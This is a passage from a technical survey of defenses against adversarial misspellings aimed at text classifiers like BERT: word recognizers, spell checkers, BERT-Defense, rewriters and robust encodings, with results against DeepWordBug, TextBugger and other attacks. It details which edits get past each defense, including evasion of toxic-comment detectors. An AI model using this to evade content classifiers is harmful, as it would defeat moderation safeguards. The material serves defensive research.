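- Background backoff turns to a larger recognizer with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, which they trained on 54,000 other film reviews from IMDB.

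They measured the word error rate (WER), the share of words that come out wrong, on test reviews with a random edit in every word of at least four letters, except very common words (stopwords). The WER was 10.2% with pass-through, 10.6% with the neutral word and 6.9% with the background recognizer. After the Deadline, the spell checker that Liu and colleagues also tested, had a WER of 11.2%, but it did better than all three on keyboard slips.

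Unknown words explain much of the difference between the backoffs, because 5.25% of the test words never occur in the training reviews and only the larger background recognizer can restore them. But the background recognizer does worse when it handles every word, with a WER of 8.7%, because it has many more words to confuse and its training reviews have different word frequencies. It is therefore best to use a small recognizer for common words and back off to a large one for the rest.

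### Sensitivity

By WER, the background recognizer should protect a classifier best. Pruthi and colleagues argue that WER leaves out how many different inputs an attacker can produce at the classifier, which they call sensitivity:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Here *s*′₁, …, *s*′<sub>*n*</sub> are the versions of sentence *s* that one kind of edit can produce in one randomly chosen word, *W* is the recognizer with its backoff, and # counts the distinct items in the list. *V* converts *W*'s output into the classifier's input format, so for a word-level classifier all unknown strings count as one item.

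As an invented example, suppose a small recognizer sees the seven misspellings made by dropping one inner letter from "miserable". It restores four of them and outputs UNK for "mierable", "miseable" and "miserale". Suppose the background recognizer restores "miseable" but gets the other two wrong.

| Backoff | What BERT can receive | Words left wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | miserable, mierable, miseable, miserale | 3 of 7 | 4/7 = 57% |
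| Neutral word | miserable, a | 3 of 7 | 2/7 = 29% |
| Background | miserable, memorable, mineral | 2 of 7 | 3/7 = 43% |

The background recognizer makes the fewest errors, but one of them turns a bad review into praise. That error outweighs the extra word the recognizer restored, because an attacker needs only one harmful version. With neutral backoff, the attacker can only delete the word's meaning.

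For classifiers that read characters or subwords, measured sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background recognizer and 11.3% with the neutral word. These figures are hard to interpret because they are plain averages over the four kinds of edit. The recognizer ignores inner swaps, so with neutral backoff all six swaps in "miserable" give the same output, and the sensitivity for that word is 1/6, or 17%, the lowest possible value. Measured sensitivity to swaps with neutral backoff is 17.5%, although swaps do no harm to this system. Sensitivity to added letters is only 0.8%, because a word has many more possible additions, even though additions do the most damage.

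Sensitivity can therefore rank backoffs under the same kind of edit, but it can't compare different kinds of edit. Multiplying sensitivity by the number of edited versions of a word gives a more meaningful comparison. If the average sensitivities held for the 201 additions to "miserable", an attacker would have about 39 different inputs to try on BERT with pass-through (19.2%) and one or two with neutral backoff (0.8%).

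### BERT behind the recognizer

The main experiment used an adaptive attack, so every misspelled review went through the defense before the classifier labeled it. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on SST reviews when the attacker could choose among all four kinds of edit.

| Defense | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 20.2 |
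| After the Deadline | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recognizer, background | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Every front end did far better than either kind of noise training. Data augmentation left BERT less accurate under attack than no defense at all. Adversarial training improved accuracy by four to six points against each kind of edit alone but by only about one point against the mixture, and when the attack made two edits, it did worse than no defense. Both retrained models had low error on their training data, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute their failure to words that the models had not seen misspelled during training. They also argue that a recognizer gets a more direct training signal, because it learns the right answer for every misspelled word, while a classifier learns only whether the whole review is positive.

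The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the recognizer trained on reviews with an edit in every word and so saw many more misspellings than the augmented classifier, whose copies had one edit each. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later reached 69.5% by training against Charmer. The attack rules differ, so that result is hard to compare with the recognizer's 75.0%, but the 47.0% in the table clearly wasn't the limit of noise training.

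The recognizer's code ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so swapping them does not change it. With neutral backoff, accuracy was 88.3% without an attack and after one or two swaps. It fell to 81.1% after one dropped letter, 78.8% after one keyboard slip and 78.0% after one added letter. With pass-through, a single swap lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 85.5%, because an unknown word reaches BERT with its letters out of order.

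### How much the choice of backoff matters

Backing off to a neutral word beat backing off to the background recognizer by two points under one edit and by half a point under two, which is weak evidence for a ranking. All eight accuracies in the table for BERT behind a front end are multiples of half a percent, which is consistent with a test on 200 reviews. The code repository for *Combating Adversarial Misspellings*, by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, has an option to test on only 200. If they used it here, the two gaps amount to four reviews and one review, and sampling error alone is about three points. The gap between neutral backoff and pass-through is more convincing, since it would be 14 reviews under one edit and 19 under two.

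The other three classifiers give more support for the sensitivity argument. The table shows accuracy under one edit of any kind, with all figures in percent. The first sensitivity column is for the word-level classifier, and the second is for classifiers that read characters.

| Backoff | WER | Sensitivity, words | Sensitivity, characters | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, characters | Accuracy, words and characters |
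|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 11.3 | 30.3 | 63.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 63.2 | 55.2 | 61.5 |
| Background | 6.9 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 59.6 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

For the word-level classifier, pass-through and the neutral word have equal sensitivity and equal accuracy. The background recognizer has the lowest WER but the highest sensitivity, and its accuracy is the lowest, one point above the undefended classifier's 58.6%. For the character-level classifier, lower sensitivity again goes with higher accuracy. The classifier that reads both words and characters is an exception because pass-through has by far the highest sensitivity but ties with the neutral word in accuracy. Among these backoffs, sensitivity therefore predicts accuracy better than WER does, but it doesn't fully determine their order because it counts the inputs an attacker can produce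 without measuring how much harm each one does.

Backing off to a neutral word can erase names, which seldom decide whether a film review is favorable but can decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pruthi and colleagues ran the same attack on 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset. Undefended BERT fell from 89.0% to 60.0% under one edit and 31.0% under two. Pass-through held accuracy at 84.5% and 81.5%, and neutral backoff held it at 82.5% under both. Neutral backoff lost five points before any attack because it replaced correctly spelled names with "a", and it led pass-through by only two pairs under two edits. After the Deadline did worse than both, at 75.8% and 61.6%. The study had no background recognizer for this task, so it doesn't show whether restoring the names would have helped.

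### What the attacker could not do

The attack's rules favor the recognizer because its encoding of a word depends on the first and last letters, which the attacker could not change. The recognizer was also trained on the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used. Even the one-edit figures, which come from an exhaustive search, are therefore only upper bounds on accuracy against a less restricted attacker.

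The greedy search behind the two-edit figures is probably weaker against a recognizer than against undefended BERT. When the recognizer fully corrects an edit, the classifier's confidence doesn't change, so the search has nothing to guide its next edit. But the recognizer reads each word in context, so two misspellings together can change an output that neither would change alone. The two-edit accuracies may therefore overstate robustness more for the defended systems than for undefended BERT.

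The attack was also weak by later standards. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared it with Charmer twice on undefended models. It succeeded on 62.19% and 49.31% of inputs, and Charmer on 97.01% and 97.24%. When Jones and colleagues let an attacker edit every word, BERT with a neutral-backoff recognizer averaged 35.3% accuracy over six tasks.

Recognizers also fail on kinds of misspelling missing from their training data. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) found that Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer did poorly at restoring the original sentences in a benchmark that includes lookalike characters, phonetic spellings such as "dreyvinn" for "driving", and missing spaces. The recognizer has no usable count for a lookalike character that never occurred in training, and it produces only one output for two words when the space between them is missing.

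## Spell checkers and context-based correctors

A spell checker does the same job as a word recognizer, but it doesn't learn from the classifier's training texts. It looks up each string in a general dictionary, and if the string is missing, it lists similar words and chooses one. Sperduti and Moreo note that many industrial systems already clean their input this way, so a spell checker is often the easiest front end to add.

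### The noisy-channel rule

The usual rule for choosing a word treats a typo as the output of a noisy channel. The typist has a word *w* in mind, the channel (a slip of the finger or of memory) distorts it, and the string *x* comes out. The best correction is the most probable word given *x*. Bayes' rule rewrites that probability in terms of two quantities that are easier to estimate:

$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_w P(w\mid x)=\arg\max_w\frac{P(x\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(x)}=\arg\max_w P(x\mid w)\,P(w)$$

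The denominator drops out because it is the same for every candidate. *P*(*w*) is the frequency of *w* in ordinary text. *P*(*x*|*w*) is the chance that someone who means *w* types *x*, which researchers estimate from collections of earlier mistakes, for example by counting how often people leave out a "t" after a "c". Lecture slides for the textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* trace the rule's use in spelling correction to IBM and AT&T Bell Labs around 1990.

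The linguist Dan Jurafsky illustrates it in his own slides with the string "acress". Two of the candidates are almost tied:

| Intended word | Mistake | Chance of the mistake | Frequency of the word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actress | left out "t" | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.70 × 10⁻⁹ |
| across | typed "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁹ |

For the typo "acress", leaving out the "t" in "actress" is over twelve times as likely as typing "e" for "o" in "across", but "across" is almost thirteen times as common a word, so it scores 3% higher. The word "acres", with an extra "s" in either of two places, scores 2.11 × 10⁻⁹. If the slides' candidates are the only possibilities, "across" has a probability of about 37%, and a corrector that always chooses it will be wrong more often than right.

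The rule also assumes that typos are accidental. An attacker chooses them, so the frequencies of accidental typos no longer describe the input. The attacker can look for strings like "acress", for which the most probable word is not the one a reader will understand.

### What a dictionary cannot do

Jurafsky's example comes from the phrase "a stellar and versatile acress". A corrector can use this context by replacing *P*(*w*) with the probability of *w* next to its neighbors, estimated, for instance, from counts of word pairs in a large text collection. If the context favors "actress" over "across" by more than 3%, the corrector chooses "actress" instead.

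A corrector that ignores context must correct a given misspelling the same way in every sentence. Jayanthi and colleagues give the example of "thaught", which means "taught" in "Who thaught you calculus?" and "thought" in "I never thaught I would be awarded the fellowship". They built a test of 4,660 such sentences by turning two different words into the same misspelling, so that no corrector without context could get more than half of them right. GNU Aspell, a free spell checker that compares spellings and sounds, corrected 10.1%. JamSpell, which also looks at sequences of three words, corrected 72.9%, and their own BERT-based corrector reached 92.5%. On 322 ambiguous misspellings selected by hand, the BERT corrector got 72.1% right and the commercial service Grammarly 71.4%, a difference of two misspellings.

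A dictionary-based spell checker misses a misspelling that is itself another word. In *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, Church and Gale (1991) describe CORRECT, a program that applied the noisy-channel rule only to words that the Unix program SPELL had rejected. Such a program leaves "form" alone when the writer meant "from". An attacker can exploit this by adding one letter to change "a stale comedy" to "a stable comedy". Context may not reveal the change, since both phrases are possible.

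### Early tests as a defense

The first researchers to try spell checkers against attacks ran them on texts that an attacker had already finished. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, the paper that introduced the attack DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug estimates how much each word affects the classifier's output, then misspells the most important words until the total edit distance reaches 30. Gao and colleagues used it on a recurrent word-level classifier of AG News items, which had 88.45% clean accuracy, and then passed the misspelled items through a Python package called autocorrect. The accuracies, in percent, were:

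| Edit to each chosen word | Under attack | After autocorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28 | 82.07 |
| Swap two neighboring letters | 14.77 | 77.34 |
| Replace one letter | 12.28 | 74.85 |
| Delete one letter | 14.06 | 62.43 |
| Replace two letters | 11.90 | 54.54 |
| Delete two letters | 14.25 | 33.67 |

Before correction, the kind of edit hardly mattered, since nearly every misspelling became UNK. After correction, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of edit, because inserted letters were the easiest to repair and deleted letters the hardest, as with the semi-character recognizer. With two letters missing from each chosen word, accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The attack did not take the corrector into account, so an adaptive attack would lower accuracy further.

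Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on 20,000 adversarial texts together with their originals. Its accuracy on misspelled text rose from about 12% to 62%, with a slight loss on clean text. The 62% is lower than the corrector's result on single replacements, though the two experiments may have used different settings.

They were nevertheless wary of correctors. The package was slow because it could not process texts in batches, and correction can remove useful evidence. In their collection of Enron emails, 70% of the unknown words occurred in spam. A classifier can learn to treat odd spellings as a sign of spam, unless a corrector fixes them first.

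Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tested both defenses against a stronger attack called TextBugger. For each word, it tries five changes and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence. The changes are to insert a space, delete an inner letter, swap two inner letters, replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighboring key, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. Li and colleagues attacked five detectors of toxic comments, including Google's Perspective API, and then ran the altered comments through a context-aware spell checker from Microsoft Azure. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

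| Detector | TextBugger | TextBugger after spell checking | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 60.1 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| IBM Classifier | 61.8 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Facebook fastText | 58.2 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 13.9 |
| ParallelDots | 82.1 | 40.3 | 79.3 | 35.1 |
| Aylien | 68.4 | 42.7 | 53.1 | 30.4 |

Spell checking roughly halved the attack success rate in most cases. Li and colleagues attribute part of TextBugger's remaining advantage to its word substitutions, of which the checker corrected fewer than 10%. A spell checker generally leaves correctly spelled words alone, so these cases are weak evidence of how well it handles character edits. But TextBugger used word substitutions less than any other change, so they can't explain most of the remaining successes. On Perspective and Aylien, the checker also repaired fewer than 40%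 of the letter swaps.

Li and colleagues also tested adversarial training, adding 2,000 adversarial texts to the training data of three classifiers of their own. On the toxic comments, the attack's success rate fell from 92.3% to 27.6% for logistic regression, from 82.5% to 15.4% for a convolutional network and from 94.8% to 11.0% for a recurrent one. Clean accuracy fell by about two points for the first two classifiers and rose by 1.6 points for the recurrent network. These results look better than the spell checker's, but the two aren't comparable because the spell checker protected other companies' models. The success rates after retraining also measure only how many adversarial texts the retrained classifiers got wrong, and Li and colleagues don't report a new search for adversarial texts against those classifiers. They considered adversarial training limited against unknown attacks because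 the defender needs to know the attacker's method and have enough examples of it.

After the Deadline later did much better in Pruthi and colleagues' adaptive test, keeping BERT's accuracy at 67.0% under one edit. However, that attack changed only the inner letters of words.

### Neural correctors with more context

NeuSpell, a toolkit from Jayanthi and colleagues, contains ten correctors, of which two are the ready-made programs Aspell and JamSpell and eight are neural networks that read the whole sentence. Jayanthi and colleagues trained the networks on 1.6 million clean sentences after misspelling about a fifth of the words. They took some of the misspellings from a list of 109,000 known errors. They generated the rest with a noisy-channel model, using 20 million corrections from a search engine's logs to estimate how often people type one letter for another after particular preceding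 letters.

In a test on nearly 70,000 misspellings in texts by learners of English, Aspell corrected 48.7%, JamSpell 68.9%, the semi-character network 76.7% and a BERT corrector 79.1%. The semi-character network did best, at 79.8%, when it also received input from ELMo, a pretrained network that represents each word based on the sentence it appears in.

Correctors can also damage correct words, which the share of errors corrected does not measure. Misspellings made up 6.8% of the words in this test, so a program that changed nothing would get 93.2% of all words right. By this measure, JamSpell scored 97.2% and Aspell 68.0%. The BERT corrector scored 93.4%, which implies that it spoiled nearly as many words as it repaired. It reached 97.9% on a smaller set of learners' essays, so the damage varies with the text.

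Jayanthi and colleagues then trained the ELMo corrector further on film reviews with the same random noise and used it to repeat Pruthi and colleagues' sentiment experiment. The table shows accuracy in percent. The attacker searches for edits that fool the corrector and classifier together.

| Classifier reads | Corrector | No edits | One dropped letter | One added letter | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
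|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2019 recognizer | 79.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 52.4 |
| Words | NeuSpell | 79.6 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| Characters | 2019 recognizer | 70.3 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 51.6 | 39.8 |
| Characters | NeuSpell | 70.9 | 61.2 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 41.0 |
| Words and characters | 2019 recognizer | 80.1 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| Words and characters | NeuSpell | 80.6 | 73.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 54.5 |

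The new corrector gained about three points against dropped letters with every classifier. Against added letters, the most damaging edit, it did anywhere from two points better to one point worse. An attacker who can choose among all the edits will mostly add letters, so the last two columns show little of the improvement.

The choice of backoff matters as much as using a better corrector. NeuSpell passes unknown words through unchanged, and the 2019 figures in the table match those for the recognizer with pass-through. With neutral backoff, the older recognizer had kept the character-level classifier at 55.2% under one edit, above both figures here. Jayanthi and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with BERT, the classifier that had benefited most from neutral backoff.

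### BERT-Defense, step by step

Every corrector so far either relies on a dictionary of whole words or learns from examples of misspelling. BERT-Defense, the method of Keller and colleagues, needs no training on misspellings. It combines edit distance with language models that already exist, and works as follows:

1. **Compare with word pieces.** The method splits the text at spaces and computes the edit distance between parts of each string and every entry in BERT's vocabulary of words and fragments. It also records where in the string each entry matches.
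2. **Propose segmentations.** A string such as "runningin" can be one damaged word or "running" followed by "in". The method adds up the smallest distances for each way of dividing the strings, turns the totals into probabilities, and keeps at most ten hypotheses for the sentence.
3. **Turn distances into probabilities.** Within a hypothesis, each position gets a probability for every matching piece.
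4. **Refine with BERT.** The method hides one position at a time, and BERT predicts the hidden piece from the others. It multiplies BERT's probabilities by those from step 3, uses the result as the new estimate, and moves to another position. It takes twice as many of these steps as there are pieces.
5. **Choose with GPT.** The method picks the most probable piece at each position, which gives one sentence per hypothesis. GPT, a language model that scores how natural a text is, rates each sentence. The method combines that rating with the probability from step 2 and outputs the best sentence.

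Steps 3 and 4 resemble the noisy-channel rule. For a damaged string *x*, a candidate piece *w* at edit distance *d*(*x*, *w*) and the surrounding context *c*, they amount to

$$P(w\mid x)=\frac{e^{-d(x,w)}}{\sum_v e^{-d(x,v)}},\qquad P(w\mid x,c)\;\propto\;P(w\mid x)\,P(w\mid c)$$

BERT-Defense makes a candidate *e* ≈ 2.7 times less probable for each additional edit, and it uses BERT's prediction in place of the word's frequency. One of Keller and colleagues' examples contains "killed at peast 10 militqnts". Edit distance can't separate "past", "least" and "beast", which are all one edit away from "peast". BERT-Defense used the context to restore "killed at least 10 militants", while a simple spell checker and the 2019 recognizer both wrote "at past 10".

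While BERT predicts the piece at one position, the pieces at the other positions are still uncertain. At each of those positions, the method therefore gives BERT an average of the candidate pieces' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. BERT was not trained on such averages, but Keller and colleagues found that its predictions were still sensible.

### How well it restores text

Keller and colleagues tested the method on attacks from Zéroe, a benchmark that Eger and Benz (2020) introduced in *From Hero to Zéroe*. The attacks are based on distortions that human readers can cope with, including lookalike characters, phonetic spellings, missing vowels and missing spaces. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, failed on them. Keller and colleagues replaced the phonetic attack, which they found too weak, and the visual attack, which was too similar to their own defense.

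Keller and colleagues compared BERT-Defense with Pyspellchecker, which uses edit distance and word frequency, and with the 2019 recognizer on 400 sentences under 19 attack settings. They also built a version of BERT-Defense with rules for particular attacks. It penalizes a change less if it replaces a character with a lookalike or adds vowels to a word that has none, and it recognizes anagrams. The table gives MoverScore, a BERT-based measure of how close the restored sentence is in meaning to the original, where higher is better.

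| Attack | BERT-Defense | BERT-Defense with special rules | Pyspellchecker | 2019 recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inner letters | 0.539 | 0.842 | 0.440 | 0.520 |
| Missing spaces | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.459 | 0.400 |
| Keyboard slips | 0.832 | 0.562 | 0.596 | 0.416 |
| Lookalike characters | 0.696 | 0.830 | 0.387 | 0.257 |
| Phonetic spellings | 0.569 | 0.587 | 0.397 | 0.302 |
| Two random attacks in a row | 0.501 | 0.451 | 0.269 | 0.232 |

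BERT-Defense without special rules seemed the most general system. It beat both competing systems on every attack in the table, though it only narrowly beat the recognizer on shuffled letters. The special rules helped most on attacks for which Keller and colleagues had written a rule. The rules' effect on keyboard typos is puzzling, because MoverScore fell from 0.832 to 0.562 while the average edit distance to the original barely changed, from 1.96 to 2.36.

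The recognizer probably lacked some of the words in the test sentences. It turned "a man ix riding" into "a man imax riding", which suggests that it still had the vocabulary of the film reviews on which Pruthi and colleagues trained it, although the test sentences were about other subjects. Its low score on the attack that shuffles inner letters also suggests missing words, because shuffling cannot change the recognizer's code for a word. This recognizer transfers badly, but a version with a vocabulary suited to the test sentences might have done better.

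Keller and colleagues also paid 27 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to restore about 60 sentences each, after showing them three examples. BERT-Defense did slightly worse than these workers overall, and the version with special rules matched them. The workers did better than the model on phonetic spellings and worse on fully shuffled words. They also made slightly more copying mistakes than BERT-Defense on unattacked sentences, so their scores are not a perfect upper limit.

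When the damage is too heavy, BERT-Defense tends to produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Given "To lrg doog's rntng in sm gras", a damaged version of "Two large dogs running in some grass", it produced "to the dogs running in the grass". Such failures explain why its average edit distance under the heaviest attack, 22.3, was worse than Pyspellchecker's 20.5 even though its MoverScore was higher. They could also mislead a classifier, because the corrected sentence reads naturally and nothing marks which parts are guesses.

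Removing the edit-distance step hurt the method most, because BERT has little reliable context in a badly damaged sentence. Removing BERT also hurt it considerably, while removing GPT made almost no difference. The method took 8 seconds on average to restore a sentence, compared with 1.34 seconds for Pyspellchecker and 0.1 seconds for the recognizer.

All these scores measure how well the text was restored, not task accuracy. Keller and colleagues chose restoration partly to allow the comparison with people and partly because a classifier can often give the right label when part of the text is missing. The attacks were also blind, damaging each sentence without checking whether the defense could repair it. The experiment therefore gives no accuracy under attack to compare with the 75.0% that BERT kept behind the 2019 recognizer.

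### Rewriting the whole text

A model that generates text can write a clean version of its input instead of correcting it word by word. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) presents such a front end, called ATINTER. It uses T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another.

To make training data, Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, on the whole training set. TextFooler changes a text one word at a time, and they paired every intermediate version with the original so that the rewriter learned to undo partial attacks as well as finished ones. They also paired each original with itself to teach the rewriter to leave clean text alone. None of these pairs contained deliberate misspellings.

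The rewriter still gave some protection against misspellings, and larger versions gave much more. The table shows results for BERT on SST-2 in percent. The attack columns give 100% minus the attack success rate.

| Front end | Parameters | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.4 | 18.6 | 31.3 |
| T5-small | 60 million | 92.4 | 17.5 | 31.4 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 92.0 | 25.3 | 40.5 |
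| T5-large | 770 million | 92.4 | 39.5 | 51.0 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 92.1 | 54.8 | 57.5 |

Against DeepWordBug, the smallest rewriter was no better than no defense, while the largest almost tripled the share of texts that withstood the attack. All of the rewriters kept clean accuracy within half a point of the undefended classifier. If the success rate counts only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly, 54.8% corresponds to an accuracy of about 50% under attack. Larger models probably did better because they are better at recognizing normal text, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They also did not try training the rewriter on misspellings.

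With T5-base, protection against DeepWordBug varied by task. The surviving share rose from 22.3% to 32.5% on another set of film reviews and from 38.9% to 49.7% on AG News, but only from 4.2% to 9.5% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Adversarial training scored 10.1% on SST-2, worse than no defense. That baseline follows a method developed for word substitutions, so it is a poor test of noise training.

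A rewriter trained to protect one classifier can also protect others. Gupta and colleagues trained one to protect BERT on SST-2. Under TextFooler attacks, it raised the share of texts that RoBERTa still classified correctly from 5.0% to 25.1%, and the share for BERT on AG News from 18.2% to 30.8%. Both results are for word substitutions, and the paper does not report the same transfer for character edits. Rewriting took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defense that retrains part of the classifier.

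The attacks needed more queries when the rewriter was in place, so they evidently searched against the rewriter and classifier together. But DeepWordBug made only 38 queries per text on average, while Charmer makes about 1,330 for a single edit. A more thorough search might find many more failures. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the rewriter is hard to attack directly because an attacker never sees its output scores. A black-box attacker doesn't need those scores, since the classifier's score shows which edits get past the rewriter.

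## Encodings that give similar words the same code

Jones and colleagues designed their front end, RobEn (short for "robust encodings"), to give a word and its misspellings the same code. The classifier then learns what each code usually means. If "miserable" and its 389 allowed misspellings all have one code, misspelling the word in any of these ways cannot change the classifier's input, even if the code is not the right word. A spelling corrector, by contrast, tries to recover the word the writer meant, and a wrong guess can mislead the classifier.

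### How a string gets its code

The whole system computes *g*(*α*(*x*)), where *α* is a fixed encoding function and *g* is the classifier. The function *α* encodes each word separately, without looking at the others:

$$\alpha(x)=[\pi(x_1),\pi(x_2),\dots,\pi(x_L)]$$

To build *π*, Jones and colleagues took the 100,000 most frequent words of a large corpus of American English, leaving out any that lacked an entry in GloVe, a standard collection of word vectors. They sorted these words into clusters, with one code per cluster. Any string then gets its code by three rules:

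1. A string in the vocabulary gets the code of its own cluster.
2. A string outside the vocabulary that is one allowed edit away from a vocabulary word gets that word's code. If there are several such words, it gets the code of the most frequent one.
3. Any other string gets a single code for unknown strings.

The code for each cluster is its most frequent word, because BERT was pretrained on English text. A classifier trained from scratch could use arbitrary symbols instead. The code for unknown strings is the mask symbol that stood for hidden words during pretraining. BERT then trains on the encoded training texts with the ordinary loss.

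None of the four strings in "thae mvie wis misreable" is likely to be in the vocabulary. The most frequent neighbor of "thae" is "the", and "wis" is one edit away from "wins" and "wigs" but also from the much more common "was". The four strings get the codes of "the", "movie", "was" and "miserable", so the classifier receives the same input as it would for the clean sentence.

An attacker can still get around Rule 1 because some misspellings are real words, such as "stable" for "stale". If the two words have the same code, the classifier cannot tell them apart. If they have different codes, the attacker can replace one with the other to change the classifier's input. Designing the clusters means making this choice for every pair of similar words.

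### Stability and fidelity

An encoding is stable if the misspellings of a word reach few codes. Jones and colleagues write *B<sub>π</sub>*(*w*) for the set of codes that the allowed versions of word *w* can reach, and ρ(*w*) for the word's relative frequency. The stability of a clustering *C* is

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

The best possible value is −1, when every word reaches only one code. The weights are the reason for rule 2. The string "aet" can come from "at" by adding a letter or from "abet" by dropping one. If "aet" gets the code of one word, the other word gains an extra reachable code, and this lowers the value less when the other word is the rarer one.

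Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable, but the classifier could not tell words apart. Jones and colleagues' *connected-component* encoding merges as few words as possible while keeping full stability for the vocabulary. It puts two words in the same cluster if they share a misspelling, or if a chain of words links them in which each word shares a misspelling with the next. These chains get long, so the encoding also merges words that have no misspelling in common. For example, "at" and "about" share none, but "abet" shares some with each of them, so all three get the same code.

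Fidelity measures how well the codes keep different words apart. Which distinctions matter depends on the task, so Jones and colleagues use a general measure that treats every pair of words as equally different. Each word *w<sub>i</sub>* has a vector *v<sub>i</sub>* with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The vector μ of a cluster is the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency, because a classifier that trains on a shared code mostly learns the meaning of its most frequent word. Fidelity is the negative of the average squared distance between a word and its cluster, where *c*(*i*) is the cluster of word *i*:

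$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

The loss is 0 when every word has its own code. For a cluster of two words with frequencies *a* and *b*, it is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is never more than twice the smaller frequency. Grouping a rare word with a common one therefore adds little loss compared with grouping two common words.

### Choosing the clusters

The *agglomerative* encoding trades the two measures off, with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

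$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

The formula for Φ only makes sense if the algorithm maximizes it, because both terms are negative scores for which higher is better, though Jones and colleagues write in places that they minimize it. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster. At each step it considers pairs of clusters that contain words sharing a misspelling and merges the pair that raises Φ the most. It stops when no merger would raise Φ.

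Suppose the vocabulary consists of "at" with frequency 0.6, "about" with 0.3 and "abet" with 0.1, and that γ is 0.3. If no words are merged, any misspelling that "abet" shares with "at" or "about" gets the other word's code, because "abet" is less frequent. "At" and its misspellings therefore have only one code, as do "about" and its misspellings. "Abet" and its misspellings have three: its own, that of "at" (through "aet") and that of "about" (through "abot"). Stability is −(0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = −1.2, fidelity is 0, and Φ is 0.7 × (−1.2) = −0.84. The table compares these values with those for the possible mergers.

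| Clusters | Codes "abet" can reach | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 3 | −1.2 | 0 | −0.840 |
| "abet" with "at" | 2 | −1.1 | −0.171 | −0.821 |
| "abet" with "about" | 2 | −1.1 | −0.150 | −0.815 |
| All together | 1 | −1.0 | −0.540 | −0.862 |

Either merger leaves "abet" with one fewer code and so improves stability by the same amount. The algorithm merges "abet" with "about" because this loses less fidelity, 2 × 0.3 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.15 compared with 2 × 0.6 × 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.171 for "at". It then stops, because adding "at" to the cluster would give two common words the same code, lowering Φ from −0.815 to −0.862.

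The grouping depends on γ. In this example, all three words share a code when γ is below about 0.20, only "abet" and "about" share one when γ is between 0.20 and 0.40, and each word has its own code above that. Jones and colleagues tried a range of values on the SST-2 film reviews. As γ rose, clean accuracy rose, but attacks also lowered it by more points, and robust accuracy first increased and then fell. They chose 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2's development set, and used the same clusters for every other task.

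### Why every attack can be checked

RobEn's classifier never receives the misspelled versions of a text. It receives only their encodings, so if *B<sub>α</sub>*(*x*) is the set of encoded texts that the allowed versions of *x* can produce, then

$$\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[g(\alpha(\tilde{x}))=y]\;=\;\min_{z\in B_\alpha(x)}\mathbf{1}[g(z)=y]$$

The encoding assigns each word a code independently, so the number of possible encodings of a text is the product of the number of codes each word can receive. If "movie" and "was" could each receive two codes, and "the" and "miserable" one each, the 431,842,320 allowed versions of "the movie was miserable" would produce only four distinct inputs. Running the classifier on those four would show whether any allowed attack succeeds.

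Jones and colleagues counted the encodings for the test texts of six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks: SST-2, MRPC, MNLI, RTE, QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). The table shows the percentage of texts whose allowed versions all have the same encoding, so no attack within the rules can have any effect on them.

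| Clusters | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 86.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 61.9 |
| Agglomerative | 65.6 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 45.9 |

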